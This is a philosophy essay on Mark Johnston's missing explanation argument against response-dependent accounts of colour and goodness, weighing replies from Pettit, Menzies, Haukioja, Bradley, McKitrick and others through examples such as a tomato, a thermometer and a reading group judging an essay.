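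Yates answers Miller with a dilemma. If an account is reductive, its equation expresses an identity of content, and Miller has given no reason to doubt substitution. If it is non-reductive, its equation has "good" on both sides, like the judgment equation, and so cannot express an identity of content. Yates therefore doubts that we could know it a priori. If he is right, premise 1 is false of the account, and Johnston can reject it without the substitution principle. So Yates thinks the principle applies wherever premise 1 is true. He accepts that this raises a problem for everyone, because if non-reductive equations are not a priori, philosophers might do better to stop using basic equations to define response-dependence.

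This answer is weak where it infers identity of content from a priori knowledge. "Carol is Dan's sibling if and only if Dan is Carol's sibling" is a priori and necessary, but it uses "sibling" on both sides, and nobody would offer it as a definition. So an equation can be circular and still be a priori. Yates could reply that we know this one because we know that being siblings is a mutual relation, and that defenders of a circular equation for "good" have to point to something comparable. That demand is fair, but it doesn't show that they cannot meet it.

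His positive case also has a gap. He claims that an equation can be a priori only if the thought of the disposition is part of the concept, but that thought need not be the whole concept. Perhaps anyone who has the concept of a good essay must believe both that good essays tend to win the approval of informed readers and that they deserve it. If so, the connection with approval might be a priori even though "good" means more than "disposed to win approval".

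The sibling example gives Miller little support, though. "Carol came to the hospital because she is Dan's sibling" and "Carol came to the hospital because Dan is her sibling" are equally good explanations, even though neither description defines the other. And "Carol is Dan's sibling because Dan is Carol's sibling" explains nothing. Substituting an equivalent description can therefore preserve an explanation without a reductive definition, and a defender of a non-reductive account of value has to say why it does not do so in the case of value.

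### How an equation can be a priori without an identity

Pettit's theory, on which "red" may name a way of reflecting light, offers a possible reason. In *Response-Dependence Theories*, he describes how people who learn "red" from the way things look can come to use it for one objective property. They want to talk about the same property, so when their impressions conflict, they look for interference, such as odd lighting, and discount the impressions it affects. Favourable conditions are those left after they exclude such influences in the way that best lets them settle on a common property. It is then a priori that something counts as red if and only if it would look red in favourable conditions. This equivalence holds because of what it takes for a property to be called "red".

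On this view, a tomato is disposed to look red because it is red. The explanation is empirical, since people had to study light and vision to discover that the way a tomato reflects light makes it look red. Yet the equation is a priori, so an a priori equation does not by itself prevent one side from explaining the other. Yates does not dispute Pettit's claim that we can know the equation a priori. He sets the theory aside because it concerns how we come to have the concept red and implies nothing about whether redness depends on our responses. But it is still an example of a basic equation that we can know a priori even though its two sides differ in content.

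This example does not refute the narrow principle as it stands, because the equation is necessary only if we tie it to eyes like our actual ones. If we do, tomatoes would still be disposed to look red to such eyes even if human eyes had evolved differently. They might lose the disposition if the laws of nature were different, but some philosophers Bradley discusses hold that the laws could not have been different. If they are right, and no other way of reflecting light would produce the same look, the equation is necessary as well as a priori. The explanation is as good as before, so the narrow principle would be false.

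That is a lot to assume, and one can reasonably reject some of it. But the example still exposes a gap in the argument for the narrow principle. That argument assumes that whatever makes an equation a priori also connects its two sides. Here a fact about naming makes the equation a priori, but physical processes connect the tomato's surface to the experience, and an empirical explanation can describe those processes.

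### What the principle can still establish

A more secure principle is that nothing causes itself, whatever we call it. Bradley's distinction between words and things helps to show why identity matters more here than a priori equivalence. He discusses Ned Block's example of dormativity, defined as a property that causes sleep. Block argues that the definition already explains why dormativity goes with sleep, so we have no reason to add a causal connection. Bradley replies that the definition mentions a causal connection, so any property that satisfies it does cause sleep. In his view, conceptual connections hold between words or concepts, while causal connections hold between the things we use them to talk about. A storm that caused a power cut did so even if we describe it, unhelpfully, as "the cause of the power cut".

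Two properties can be causally connected even if we know a priori that they go together, which supports Pettit. But Johnston's argument still works against anyone who identifies goodness with the disposition, because a property cannot cause itself, even when two different expressions pick it out. This holds even if we discovered the identity.

If an account identifies goodness with the disposition to win approval, the publisher's statement that the essay is disposed to win approval because it is good fails as a causal explanation. The failure of the stronger principle in the case of the triangles does not change this. It also does not allow the reading group to count the essay's goodness as a second cause of their approval on Tuesday, because if goodness is the disposition, either both caused the approval or neither did.

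Accounts that assert only an a priori equation can avoid the missing explanation argument, but they then need to explain what goodness is. On a version of Pettit's theory applied to essays, "good" could name whatever features, such as a clear argument and well-chosen examples, draw the approval by which we learn to use the word. The publisher could then truly say that the manuscript is disposed to win readers over because it is good. But its goodness would consist in the argument and the examples, and readers' approval would explain only why "good" names those features.

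## Having a disposition and showing it: two things to explain

Johnston starts from the belief that a canary's being yellow helps explain how it looks when we see it, but his premise is about why yellow things are disposed to look yellow. In *Found: The Missing Explanation* (1993), Peter Menzies and Philip Pettit argue that the missing explanation argument depends on confusing a thing's looking yellow with its being disposed to look yellow. According to Yates, they accept the substitution principle but deny that it applies here, because "x is disposed to look red" expresses one thing in the equation and another in the explanation that we ordinarily accept.

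### The two readings

A glass vase that has stood on a shelf for years has been fragile the whole time. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) puts it, nothing about an object's actual behaviour ever seems necessary for it to have the dispositions it has. So even if the vase never breaks, we can ask why it is fragile. A good answer would describe the vase itself, such as the irregular atomic structure mentioned in an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An explanation of why a thing has a disposition is a possession explanation.

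If the vase falls and breaks, we can also ask why it broke. "Because it was fragile" is now a reasonable answer, since a steel vase would have survived the fall. An explanation of why the result occurred on a particular occasion is a manifestation explanation.

Menzies and Pettit think that "Why is x disposed to look red?" can ask for either. It may ask why the thing has this disposition and not some other, or why the thing looks red when the circumstances are right. Here are both explanations for a tomato and for the essay, before and after we use the equations to replace "red" and "good":

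| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tomato, possession | The tomato is disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions because it is red. | The tomato is disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions because it is disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions. |
| Tomato, manifestation | The tomato looked red to the cook this morning because it is red. | The tomato looked red to the cook this morning because it is disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions. |
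| Essay, possession | The essay is disposed to win the approval of informed readers because it is good. | The essay is disposed to win the approval of informed readers because it is disposed to win the approval of informed readers. |
| Essay, manifestation | The reading group approved of the essay on Tuesday because it is good. | The reading group approved of the essay on Tuesday because it is disposed to win the approval of informed readers. |

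Only the possession explanations turn into "p because p". The manifestation explanations avoid this because they concern particular occasions. "Tomatoes look red to normal observers because they are disposed to look red to normal observers" is close to a repetition if the first half describes what generally happens.

Menzies and Pettit argue that the equation concerns having the disposition, whereas the reasons for thinking that we see colours support only the manifestation explanation. Those reasons support saying that the canary looked yellow this morning because it is yellow, and someone who thinks that yellow is a disposition can say this too.

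I doubt that the English sentence is ambiguous, because the word "disposed" makes it hard to read as a question about a single occasion. But Menzies and Pettit do not need it to be ambiguous. They could say that we don't hold Johnston's premise, and that it looks compelling because it resembles one we do hold.

They also describe the question about the occasion as asking what triggers the disposition, but "because it is red" answers a slightly different question. The cook triggered the tomato's disposition to look red this morning by switching on the light and looking. Given that trigger, "because it is red" explains why the cook had an experience of red and not of green. So their reply works only if the disposition itself helps explain the experience. Yates objects that this explanation, though not a solecism, will be false if dispositions do not cause what they are dispositions for. Pettit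 himself did not rely on the 1993 reply. In *Response-Dependence Theories*, he prefers his own theory, partly because it avoids this problem.

### Johnston's stronger condition on perception

Johnston replied in *Are Manifest Qualities Response-Dependent?* (1998). He accepts that dispositions explain their manifestations, which, as Yates points out, is why he needed a further argument. He argues that the manifestation explanation is not enough, because we can sense a quality only if it also explains why things are disposed to appear to have it. If he is right, anyone who thinks that we see colours has to accept the possession explanation, and the original argument succeeds.

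A thermometer helps to show the appeal of this condition. A cook puts one into a pan of water and the needle moves to 80. Even before the thermometer went in, the water was apt to move the needle to 80, because its temperature was 80 degrees. Suppose we call anything "eightyish" if it is apt to move this needle to 80, by whatever means. The hot water is eightyish, and so is a pan of cold water with a suitably placed magnet underneath. We can say that the needle moved because the pan was eightyish, in the sense in which the vase broke because it was fragile. But it would be odd to say that the thermometer detects eightyishness, since being eightyish is just having the power to move the needle to 80. The thermometer detects temperature, which gives the hot water that power.

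If eyes detect color the way thermometers detect temperature, then we can see that a tomato is red only if its redness gives it the power to look red. On a dispositional theory, redness is just that power, so it can't be what gives the tomato the power.

The condition allows us to perceive some dispositions. We can feel that a cushion is soft, and its softness is presumably a disposition to give way under pressure. This disposition explains why the cushion is also disposed to feel soft to us. The condition rules out perceiving a quality only if the quality is a disposition to produce the very experience by which we are supposed to sense it. A response-dependent account says that red is a disposition of this kind.

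In 1992, Johnston himself thought that vision could acquaint us with dispositions of this kind, and others still hold a similar view. López De Sa (2013), in *The Aposteriori Response-Dependence of the Colors*, argues that colours are by nature tied to producing the relevant experiences, and that this tie allows those experiences to reveal what colours are. He also thinks that we find out whether a property is response-dependent largely a posteriori, so he does not rely on the a priori equation that Johnston attacks.

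### Miller's weaker condition

Alexander Miller returned to the argument in *The Missing-Explanation Argument Revisited* (2001). According to Yates, Miller denies that the possession explanation is necessary for a quality to be one that we sense. He thinks a weaker condition is enough, for example that things look red, when they do, because they are disposed to look red. A dispositional theory can meet this condition.

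Everyday examples give Miller some support. Someone who puts on a coarse wool sweater may say they feel how itchy it is. Itchiness is plausibly just the disposition to make people itch. The sweater has this disposition because of its stiff fibres, and it would be empty to add that it makes people itch because it is itchy. If the wearer really does feel its itchiness, Johnston's condition is too strong.

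Johnston could answer that the wearer feels an itch and rough fibres, and concludes from these that the sweater is itchy. He similarly describes feeling sick and taking an apricot to be the cause. The apricot example also suggests an objection to Miller. If the apricot made Johnston sick because it was disposed to make him sick, then being nauseating meets the weaker condition just as well as being red does. Yet we don't think of nausea as a way of perceiving a quality of apricots, or at least not in the way we think of vision as a way of perceiving colour.

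This would refute Miller only if he were offering a complete account of perception. He just needs to say what explanatory link perception requires, and perceiving a quality may take more than that link. An experience of red, for example, presents the colour as being on the tomato's surface, while nausea presents nothing as being on the apricot's surface. A difference of this kind could explain why we see red but don't perceive the nauseating, without any claim about why tomatoes are disposed to look red.

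I think Miller's case is slightly stronger here. The thermometer example is persuasive if colours are like temperatures, but the dispositional theory denies that they are. Both sides believe that colours make a difference to what we see, but this doesn't settle which condition is right. Johnston therefore needs support for the possession explanation that doesn't come from a theory of perception, and ordinary speech seems to provide it. If you asked people why a tomato in a closed cupboard would look red to anyone who opened the door, most would say "because it's red".

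### Whether the possession explanation is empirical

Jussi Haukioja replied to Johnston's new version of the argument in 2006. He argues that the explanation that is supposed to be incompatible with a response-dependent account is not empirical, and only looks empirical because of the way Johnston sets up the argument. If Haukioja is right, the substitution principle does not apply to this explanation, just as it does not apply to "he is a bachelor because he is an unmarried man".

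An example shows how the setting could mislead us. Suppose engineers tell us that whatever is in a sealed box would look red to anyone who lifted the lid. The box might contain a red tomato, a green tomato and a lamp that floods the box with red light when the lid is lifted, or a green tomato and a gas that disturbs colour vision. We investigate, find no lamp and no gas, and conclude that the thing in the box would look red because it is red. We seem to have made an ordinary discovery by ruling out the other explanations.

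But the equation for red is about how a thing would look to normal observers in normal conditions. Light from a red lamp is not normal, and neither is an observer who has inhaled the gas, so a green tomato in either of those boxes would not have that disposition. When we ruled out the lamp and the gas, we learned that the thing had the disposition, but not why it had it. If we had known from the start that it had the disposition, there would have been no alternatives to "because it is red" left to rule out.

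People who give this answer may be giving a reason for their prediction, as when someone says "he must be unmarried, because he's a bachelor". The speaker is using "because" correctly, but is not explaining what makes the man unmarried.

Saul Kripke's example of the standard metre helps show what Johnston would need. Until 1960, a metre was by definition the distance between two marks on a metal bar kept near Paris. Suppose that a carpenter's rod exactly matches that distance, and that someone explains this by saying that the rod is a metre long. If "a metre long" simply means "as long as the distance between those marks", the explanation does not give a further fact about the rod that made it match. It still sounds empirical, especially if the carpenter had measured the rod with a tape beforehand, but the tape only gave the carpenter an earlier way of finding out that the rod would match.

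On Kripke's view, by contrast, the bar picks out a certain length, and "metre" names that length. The bar might not have had that length, because someone might have heated it and made it longer. We can now really explain why the rod matches the bar, since both have that length. But the statement that a thing is a metre long if and only if it matches the bar is no longer a necessary truth, even if we can know it a priori.

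Neither reading of "metre" gives us an equation that is a priori and necessary and also has one side empirically explaining the other. Johnston can accept this, because his argument that red is not response-dispositional relies on the claim that no concept combines all these features. If "red" works as "metre" does for Kripke, Johnston's conclusion follows, and we have something close to Pettit's theory. The question is whether our feeling that the explanation is empirical is good evidence that "red" works this way. Haukioja's reply gives us a reason to distrust that feeling, because the setting of an example can produce it even when the explanation is not empirical.

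Someone who finds the possession explanation too natural to give up could change the theory of red instead. Bradley (2011), in *Functionalist response-dependence avoids missing explanations*, agrees with Johnston that the usual formulation of response-dependence is flawed, and proposes a change like the one from behaviourism to functionalism. Behaviourists took pain to be a disposition to wince and behave in similar ways, whereas functionalists take it to be a state that causes such behaviour. On the same approach, red is a property that causes things to look red, and the possession explanation becomes "the tomato is disposed to look red because it has a property that causes things to look red". This explanation is barely informative, but it differs from "p because p" because it attributes the disposition to some feature of the tomato, and philosophers disagree about whether every disposition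 must have such a basis.

### Which explanation we need for value

Johnston's stronger condition applies to qualities that we sense, so it matters whether we sense values. In *The Authority of Affect* (2001), Johnston argues that, in favourable conditions, some of our feelings are states in which we literally sense that things have certain values. Part of his case is that someone never moved by beauty, charm or horror would be ignorant of those values in their particular forms. He allows that we need not be stirred every time, and that a cool appraisal may sometimes be appropriate. He also admits that such ignorance does not by itself show that we sense values.

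In *Sensing values?*, Wedgwood (2001) objects that two rival views may explain everything Johnston starts from equally well: the dispositional view, and the projectivist view that we project our feelings onto things when we attribute values to them. He adds that a feeling might disclose a value to us without being a way of sensing it. If so, we can accept that feelings teach us about value without accepting the possession explanation.

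Even if Johnston is right about charm and horror, his view may not extend to the goodness of an essay. To judge this, a reader may have to follow the argument for an hour, remember how it began and decide whether the conclusion is justified, which is not much like seeing that a canary is yellow.

Most of what we say about value needs only the manifestation explanation. We say, for example, that the reading group approved on Tuesday because the essay is good, or that a novel has kept its readers for a century because it is good. The second claim covers many more occasions, but a defender of response-dependence can treat it the same way, as explaining a long run of approvals by a disposition the novel had throughout.

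The publisher's claim that a manuscript is disposed to win readers over because it is good is harder to treat in this way. The publisher may only be giving a reason for a prediction, as in the remark about the bachelor. But the publisher may also mean that readers will like the manuscript because it is good and not because the author is famous. Here, stating the equation carefully does not remove the rival explanation, because informed readers, as we defined them, can still be impressed by a famous name. A poor essay by a celebrated author might be disposed to win their approval, so the publisher's claim rules out a real possibility.

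This helps Johnston less than it might seem to, because it shows that our equation is false as it stands. We could repair it by requiring that the readers not know who wrote the essay. But an essay can also win approval by flattering its readers' politics, so we would need another condition. If this process ends, we have an a priori equation, and Haukioja's reply applies, because no rivals remain to make the possession explanation look empirical. If it never ends, we have no a priori equation, and the account fails regardless of the missing explanation argument. We could easily end it by requiring that nothing distract the readers from the essay's quality, but this is a "whatever it takes" condition.

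We have some hope of completing the list for colour, because Wright's conditions of good light, a clear view and normal eyesight exclude most of what could make a thing look the wrong colour. We seem to have less hope for value, because we can describe readers who are calm, well informed and attentive, and still wonder whether they approve of the essay because it is good or because they all grew up with the same prejudices.

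A thought experiment about changing everyone's responses suggests the same difference. Suppose surgeons alter everyone so that whatever looked red yesterday looks green today, and vice versa. On the simplest dispositional theory, grass is now red. Many people find this absurd, but Yates does not, at least for colour. He is less sure about the moral case, in which everyone comes to approve of cruelty. We want to be able to say that such people are disposed to approve of cruelty even though it is bad, whereas we are disposed to approve of kindness because it is good. The claim about kindness is a possession explanation.

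Suppose Euthyphro updates his view in the *Euthyphro* and says that the holy is whatever the gods are disposed to love. When Socrates asks whether the gods love a holy act because it is holy, Euthyphro can say yes, just as we say that a vase broke because it was fragile. He can still hold that the gods' dispositions settle what is holy, so Socrates has not refuted him. To raise the old question about the order of determination, Socrates would have to ask why the gods are disposed to love such acts.

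## Which property could cause approval: the disposition, the role or the causal base

If "good" means "disposed to win approval", the sentence "The reading group approved on Tuesday because the essay is good" is not a misuse of language, but it may still be false. It is true only if the essay's disposition to win approval can help explain why the group approved, and some philosophers deny that a disposition can ever cause its manifestation, which here is the approval.

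A defender of response-dependence might therefore identify goodness with some other property connected with approval. Suppose the group approved of the essay because of its clear argument and well-chosen examples. These features are the causal base of the essay's disposition, because they cause a reader's approval. The essay also has a role property, the property of having some feature or other that causes informed readers to approve. An essay with no argument could have the same role property if its jokes caused informed readers to approve.

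### The dormitive virtue

At the end of Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), a doctor examining a candidate for a medical degree asks him why opium makes people sleep. The candidate answers, in mock Latin, that opium contains a dormitive virtue, whose nature is to make the senses drowsy, and the assembled doctors are delighted. "Virtue" here means power, so his answer is that opium makes people sleep because it has the power to make people sleep. Philosophers still use "dormitive virtue" for explanations that only seem to explain.

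The doctor asked why opium in general causes sleep, but citing a dormitive virtue can tell us more when we ask why one person fell asleep. Suppose a guest falls asleep at dinner, and we learn that the wine contained something with a dormitive virtue. We then no longer need to attribute the guest's sleep to a late night or boring conversation. Bradley cites a similar remark by Donald Davidson. If putting a thing in water caused it to dissolve, it does not follow that the thing is water-soluble, so we learn something more when we hear that it is.

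Molière's joke therefore doesn't show that dispositions never explain anything. But an explanation can be informative without naming a cause. McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, calls a property causally relevant to an event if it is apt for mention in a causal explanation of the event, and causally efficacious if it makes a difference to what happens, whether or not we would mention it. In her example, Johnny has a white baseball and a yellow foam ball, and someone explains a broken window by saying that he threw the white one. The colour is worth mentioning because it tells us which ball he threw, but it didn't help break the window.

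Frank Jackson thinks that a glass's fragility is relevant to its breaking without being efficacious, meaning that the fragility does not cause the breaking. When we hear that a glass broke because it was fragile, we learn that its own nature was responsible rather than some peculiarity in the way it was struck.

The reading group may not mind if the essay's goodness is only relevant in this sense, but someone who thinks that we perceive values should, because we can perceive a quality only if it affects us. According to Yates, Robert Pargetter argued in 1988 that moral properties cannot be both response-dependent and perceptible, since dispositions do not cause anything. Yates adds that if Pargetter is right about dispositions, we seem to project response-dependent properties onto the world instead of detecting them. The "qualified realism" that made such accounts attractive would then not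 be realism.

### Whether a disposition is too close to its result

Ned Block doubted that a pill's dormitivity causes sleep, on the grounds that the definition of "dormitive" already explains why dormitive pills bring sleep. Bradley replied that the definition itself mentions a causal connection. McKitrick adds that Block has removed at most one reason for believing that dormitivity causes sleep, since a property can be relevant to an event in more than one way.

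Bradley's answer depends on a change to Block's definition. Block counts a pill as dormitive if it has some property that causally guarantees sleep. Bradley shortens this, so that dormitivity is a property that causes sleep. He says in a note that he doesn't think anything is lost, but the change loses the distinction between dormitivity and the property that causes sleep. On the shorter definition, dormitivity itself is a cause if it exists at all. Block's definition guarantees only that the pill has a property that causes sleep, which could be its chemical structure. So we can accept everything Bradley says about definitions and causes and still wonder whether the disposition is one of the causes.

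Jackson's objection concerns the properties, not their definitions. He appeals to a principle he finds in David Hume, that whatever a thing causes, it might not have caused. A lethal injection fits this principle. It always causes a death, because we wouldn't call it lethal otherwise, but the substance in the syringe would have been harmless if the laws of nature had been suitably different. Jackson thinks fragility would violate the principle if it caused breaking. In every possible world, a fragile glass is one that would break if dropped, so fragility would cause breaking necessarily.

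McKitrick finds a gap in this argument. Every fragile thing must have some property that causes it to break when dropped. But if that property is fragility itself in one glass, it doesn't follow that it must be fragility in every other fragile thing. Similarly, every murder victim must have a killer, but if someone killed one victim, it doesn't follow that the same person killed them all. Fragility could therefore cause a breaking contingently, which is all that Hume's principle requires.

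The logic is right, but it has the odd result that two equally fragile glasses could break in the same way, one because of its fragility and the other not. McKitrick also considers a version of the principle that is about events and so avoids her first reply. Dropping a fragile glass in the right conditions cannot fail to cause a breaking, so on this version the dropping would not be a genuine cause. She responds by doubting the principle. Negatively charged particles repel one another, and it is far from obvious that a particle could be negatively charged without being disposed to do this. If it could not, Hume's principle implies that negative charge never causes repulsion. Robert Stalnaker holds that we cannot separate properties like charge from the causal powers they confer, and Sydney Shoemaker says the same of every property.

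The example of charge makes it hard to reject a cause just because it is necessarily tied to its effect. But it gives only limited support to the claim that an essay's disposition to win approval causes that approval. As far as we know, a particle has no more basic property that does the repelling in place of its charge. The essay's disposition, however, depends on its argument and examples, and these may be what causes the approval.

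### Whether the features leave anything for the disposition to do

Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson argued in 1982 that a disposition's causal base makes the disposition itself idle. McKitrick calls this the "No Work" argument. Applied to the essay, it runs as follows:

1. The essay's disposition to win approval has a causal base, its clear argument and well-chosen examples.
2. The disposition is a different property from this base, since other essays have the disposition without these features.
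3. When informed readers read the essay in the right conditions, the base is enough to bring about their approval.
4. If some properties are enough to bring about an effect, no other property helps to cause it.

It follows that the disposition does not help to cause approval.

One reply rejects premise 2 by identifying the disposition with the whole range of its possible bases. Being disposed to win approval would then be the property of having a clear argument, or good jokes, or anything else that would win approval. David Lewis and Jaegwon Kim object that such an "either ... or" property is too mixed to cause anything. McKitrick thinks only some of these properties are too mixed. Opiates have different chemical structures, but they all relieve pain by binding to the same receptors in the brain, so it is reasonable to treat them as one kind. Things that provoke an animal form a much looser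 group, since one may be red, another may move in a certain way, and another may smell of blood.

For essays, the answer depends on how good essays affect us. If they all work in the same way, for example by making something easier to understand, then the many features that cause approval are like the opiates. If we approve of one essay because of its argument, another because of its jokes and a third because of the rhythm of its sentences, then goodness looks more like provocativeness, and this reply doesn't help much.

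McKitrick prefers to reject premise 4. The usual reason for accepting it is that an effect with two sufficient causes is a coincidence, as when two assassins shoot the same victim at the same moment, and it would be bizarre if such a coincidence happened every time a glass broke. She replies that the assassins are involved in two separate events, whereas a disposition and its base belong to one object. She gives the example of a crimson cape that provokes a bull. The cape reflects light in a certain way, and it is crimson, red and coloured. We can suppose that each of these properties follows from the one before. If premise 4 is true, at most one of them helped to provoke the bull, and it's hard to see why it would be that one rather than another.

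This is a good reason to doubt premise 4, but it doesn't show that dispositions are causes. The properties on McKitrick's list are more and less specific properties of the cape, and none of them is defined in terms of the bull. We can accept that the bull charged because the cape was crimson and because it was red, and still hesitate to count its provocativeness as a further cause.

The group would not have approved if the essay had not been disposed to win approval, but this doesn't show that the disposition caused the approval. McKitrick cites Block's example of a metal rod that heats up and sets off a bomb. The metal's electrical conductivity always rises along with its thermal conductivity. The bomb would not have exploded if the electrical conductivity had not risen, but the thermal conductivity caused the explosion.

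McKitrick's own test for causal relevance is whether the property belongs to a set of properties that, given the laws of nature, is sufficient for the effect but would not be if any member were removed. An effect may have more than one such set, so the disposition could belong to one and the causal base to another. But she admits that the test counts too many properties as causally relevant and needs a further condition, and whether dispositions pass depends on that condition. She returned to the question in *Are Dispositions Causally Relevant?* (2005), where she compares several accounts of causal relevance and concludes that, on the most plausible ones, dispositions are causally relevant.

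If she is right, the essay's goodness can be its disposition to win approval and still help to cause what happened on Tuesday, so Pargetter's objection fails. This doesn't help the publisher, because the essay's disposition to win approval still cannot explain itself. Goodness also still depends entirely on readers. If informed readers had found clear arguments tedious, the same essay might not have been good.

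### Explaining without causing

Even if premise 4 is true and only the essay's argument and examples cause approval, "because it is good" could still be a legitimate explanation. In *Program Explanation* (1990), Jackson and Philip Pettit describe how a property can explain an event by ensuring that some cause of the event is present.

When a sealed flask of boiling water cracks, the impact of particular molecules at a particular spot breaks the glass. But the boiling is also a good explanation of the crack, because at that temperature some molecules are practically bound to hit the glass hard enough. If these had not broken it, others would have. The temperature is not itself one of the impacts. Jackson and Pettit compare it to a computer program, which ensures that suitable electronic events occur without being one of them.

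The essay's role property can explain approval in the same way. Suppose the second example won everyone over on Tuesday, but if the group had skipped that page, the essay's answer to an obvious objection would have won them over instead. Someone who mentions only the second example gives the actual cause but may suggest that the group's approval depended on it. Saying that the essay "has something in it that wins over informed readers" leaves out that detail but better conveys that the group would have approved without the example.

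The two cases are not quite alike, because physicists had to discover that boiling water contains fast molecules, whereas it is true by definition that an essay with some feature that causes approval has a feature that causes approval. The role property ensures that there is a cause in the way that being a parent ensures that there is a child. So the explanation is informative only because the essay might have lacked the role property and the group might have approved for other reasons.

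### Bradley's functionalist version

Bradley's 2011 functionalist proposal, which characterises red or good as a property that causes the response, may not change anything. McKitrick starts from a common definition on which to have a disposition is to have some property that causes the result in the right conditions, and Yates describes response-dependent properties in almost the same words. On that definition, the essay's disposition and its role property are the same property.

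In a note to a paper on functionalism, Bradley hints at the difference by describing functional properties, roughly, as dispositional properties that have "lower-level realizers", meaning underlying features that produce their effects. If this distinguishes them from other dispositions, some dispositions could lack such features. Philosophers call these bare dispositions, and a particle's charge may be an example. Many deny that they are possible, but McKitrick defends them in a later chapter of her thesis.

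Bradley's reply to Johnston seems to need bare dispositions to be at least conceivable. His version allows the publisher to say this:

- The essay is disposed to win the approval of informed readers because it has some feature that causes informed readers to approve.

If we can conceive of a bare disposition, this statement is not of the form "p because p", since it rules out the possibility that the essay has a tendency to win approval which nothing in it accounts for. If every disposition has a causal base by definition, the two halves of the statement are equivalent a priori and necessarily, and it is hard to see how one could empirically explain the other. Even on the first, more favourable view, the publisher gains very little, because nobody supposed that an essay could win readers over without anything in it that did so.

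The role property is more useful for explaining particular approvals. Bradley accepts that a functionalist version of response-dependence has to answer the complaint that its explanations are empty. His wincing example suggests an answer, because the explanation in it rules out both causes outside the person, such as a wizard's spell, and internal causes that aren't the sort of state that routinely causes wincing, such as a random firing of the nerves.

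Both sorts of rival explanation can arise for the essay. The author's presence in the room, like the spell, is an outside cause. The case would be more like the freak firing of nerves if the group approved because the essay mentions a small seaside town where several members spent happy childhoods. The mention is a feature of the essay, but it would not lead most informed readers to approve. If the group approved because the essay has a feature that regularly leads informed readers to approve, then neither the author's presence nor the mention of the town was the reason.

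Someone might still find the explanation too cheap. Jerry Fodor made this complaint about functionalism by imagining an explanation of how people answer questions correctly: their heads contain a universal question-answering device. Bradley grants that a full explanation would describe the underlying features, but points out that the functional one tells us to look for them inside the thing. In the same way, we learn to study the essay and not the room. (Someone who knows only that a reward model, an AI component trained to predict human approval, gave a text a high score is in a similar position.)

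Bradley also blames some of the apparent triviality on the example. Real pain causes anxiety and calls for help as well as wincing, and injury or loss can cause it. We could likewise give goodness a richer role, so that a good essay is one with features that lead informed readers to approve of it, return to it and recommend it to friends. "They approved because it is good" would then let us predict some of what those readers will do next. But every addition to the role is another fact about readers, so goodness depends on them as much as it did when we identified it with the disposition.

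### When the features themselves are the goodness

The phrase "the property that causes approval" is ambiguous in the way "the prime minister" is. It can refer to a role, which different things can fill at different times, or to whatever fills it now. Jonathan Cohen, who defends a functionalist theory of colour, says that red is the property that disposes its bearers to look red. This description could also refer to either the role or its occupant. On Pettit and Jackson's theory of reference, "red" names the occupant, for example a way of reflecting light.

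Pettit (2003), in *Looks as Powers*, denies that people ordinarily think of redness either as a disposition or as whatever underlies one. To do so, they would need the concepts of a red sensation, a normal observer and normal conditions, and he thinks it "surely crazy" to require all this of everyone who knows what red is. They think of redness as a quality they can see and point to, which leaves open which property that quality is. Pettit identifies it with the property that underlies the disposition, because redness affects us causally (it "hits us in the eyes"), whereas he thinks a disposition shows itself in its results without causing them in this way.

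Pettit accepts that the disposition matters to us. He borrows an old distinction between a thing's real essence, its underlying nature, and its nominal essence, which marks it out for the people who name it. If redness is a way of reflecting light, physicists can tell us its real essence, while its nominal essence is that it makes things look red. On a dispositional theory, the two are the same. Pettit says we come to see red *through* its power to look red to us, though we don't see it *as* a power.

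This theory identifies an essay's goodness with its argument and examples, the features that Prior, Pargetter and Jackson thought did all the causing. It is compatible with the publisher's claim, since the argument and examples give the essay its disposition. It also restores the reading group's explanation, since the argument and examples caused the group to approve on Tuesday. The theory is consistent with Hume's principle, because readers might have disliked clear arguments.

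The gain in information is smaller. On this theory, someone who says "they approved because it is good" refers to the argument and the examples, but need not know that these are what make the essay good. Before chemistry, people could truly say that the crops failed for lack of water without knowing what water was made of. The speaker can tell a listener only that the essay has whatever it is that wins over informed readers, which is also what we learned from the role explanation. A listener can therefore learn almost the same thing on each theory, although the theories differ about what the sentence refers to.

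If goodness is the causal base, it no longer depends on our responses. Had readers found clear arguments tedious, the essay would still have had the features we call goodness, but those readers would have used the word "good" for something else. Yates notes that Pettit's account of concepts is compatible with either view of what "red" names, so choosing the base is a further step.

### Where the comparison with colour breaks down

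This independence fits what most people want to say about cruelty to animals. If everyone came to approve of such cruelty overnight, it would still lack the features that "good" actually names, such as (perhaps) relieving suffering, so it would not have become good.

But the theory has a problem when two communities respond differently. Yates describes Sean Holland's argument about a planet called Twin Earth. Suppose people on Earth judge actions good only if they are done from duty, while people on Twin Earth judge actions good only if they have good consequences. If each community's responses fix what its word "good" refers to, the two words refer to different things. A visitor from Twin Earth could then say that breaking a certain promise was good, an Earthling could say that it was not, and both could be right. Yet they seem to disagree, just as philosophers on Earth do when they argue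 about duty and consequences. Holland directs the argument at theories on which "good" refers to a disposition to affect people as they actually are, but it applies equally if the word refers to the causal base of that disposition.

We don't have the same reaction in the case of colour. If people on another planet had different eyes and used the word "red" for a different way of reflecting light, we would translate their word differently and see nothing to argue about.

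Mark LeBar has a reply to Holland that Yates finds promising. LeBar argues that the two communities must differ in psychological temperament. If that difference does not justify the visitors' judgments, we need not worry that they disagree with us. If it does, people with another temperament can have good grounds for approving of different actions, and tying goodness to our own responses would be chauvinistic. This reply may rescue a response-dependent account that lets goodness vary with the population, but it does not help a defender of the causal base, who made goodness independent of changes in readers by tying the word "good" to readers as they are.

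New kinds of merit raise another difficulty. Good essays differ so much that "good" would have to name a long list of features. Pettit allows something similar for colour when he says that redness may be a disjunction of several underlying properties. Suppose that someone writes an essay in a new form, and informed readers rightly admire it for a feature that no earlier essay had. If "good" names only the features that have won approval so far, this essay is not good in the new respect, which is absurd. So the list has to include every feature, known or not, that would win the approval of informed readers as they actually are.

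But this brings the theory most of the way back to the role property. McKitrick counts properties as the same if exactly the same possible things have them, and by this standard "having one of the features on the complete list" and "having some feature that would win over informed readers as they actually are" are the same property. A defender of the base could distinguish properties more finely and identify goodness with only the first. Even so, features would be on the list only because they win approval, so the objection that such a mixed property can't cause anything applies here too. The defender could avoid this objection by saying that goodness is a different property in different essays, but it would then be hard to explain what we mean when we call one essay better than another of a quite different kind.

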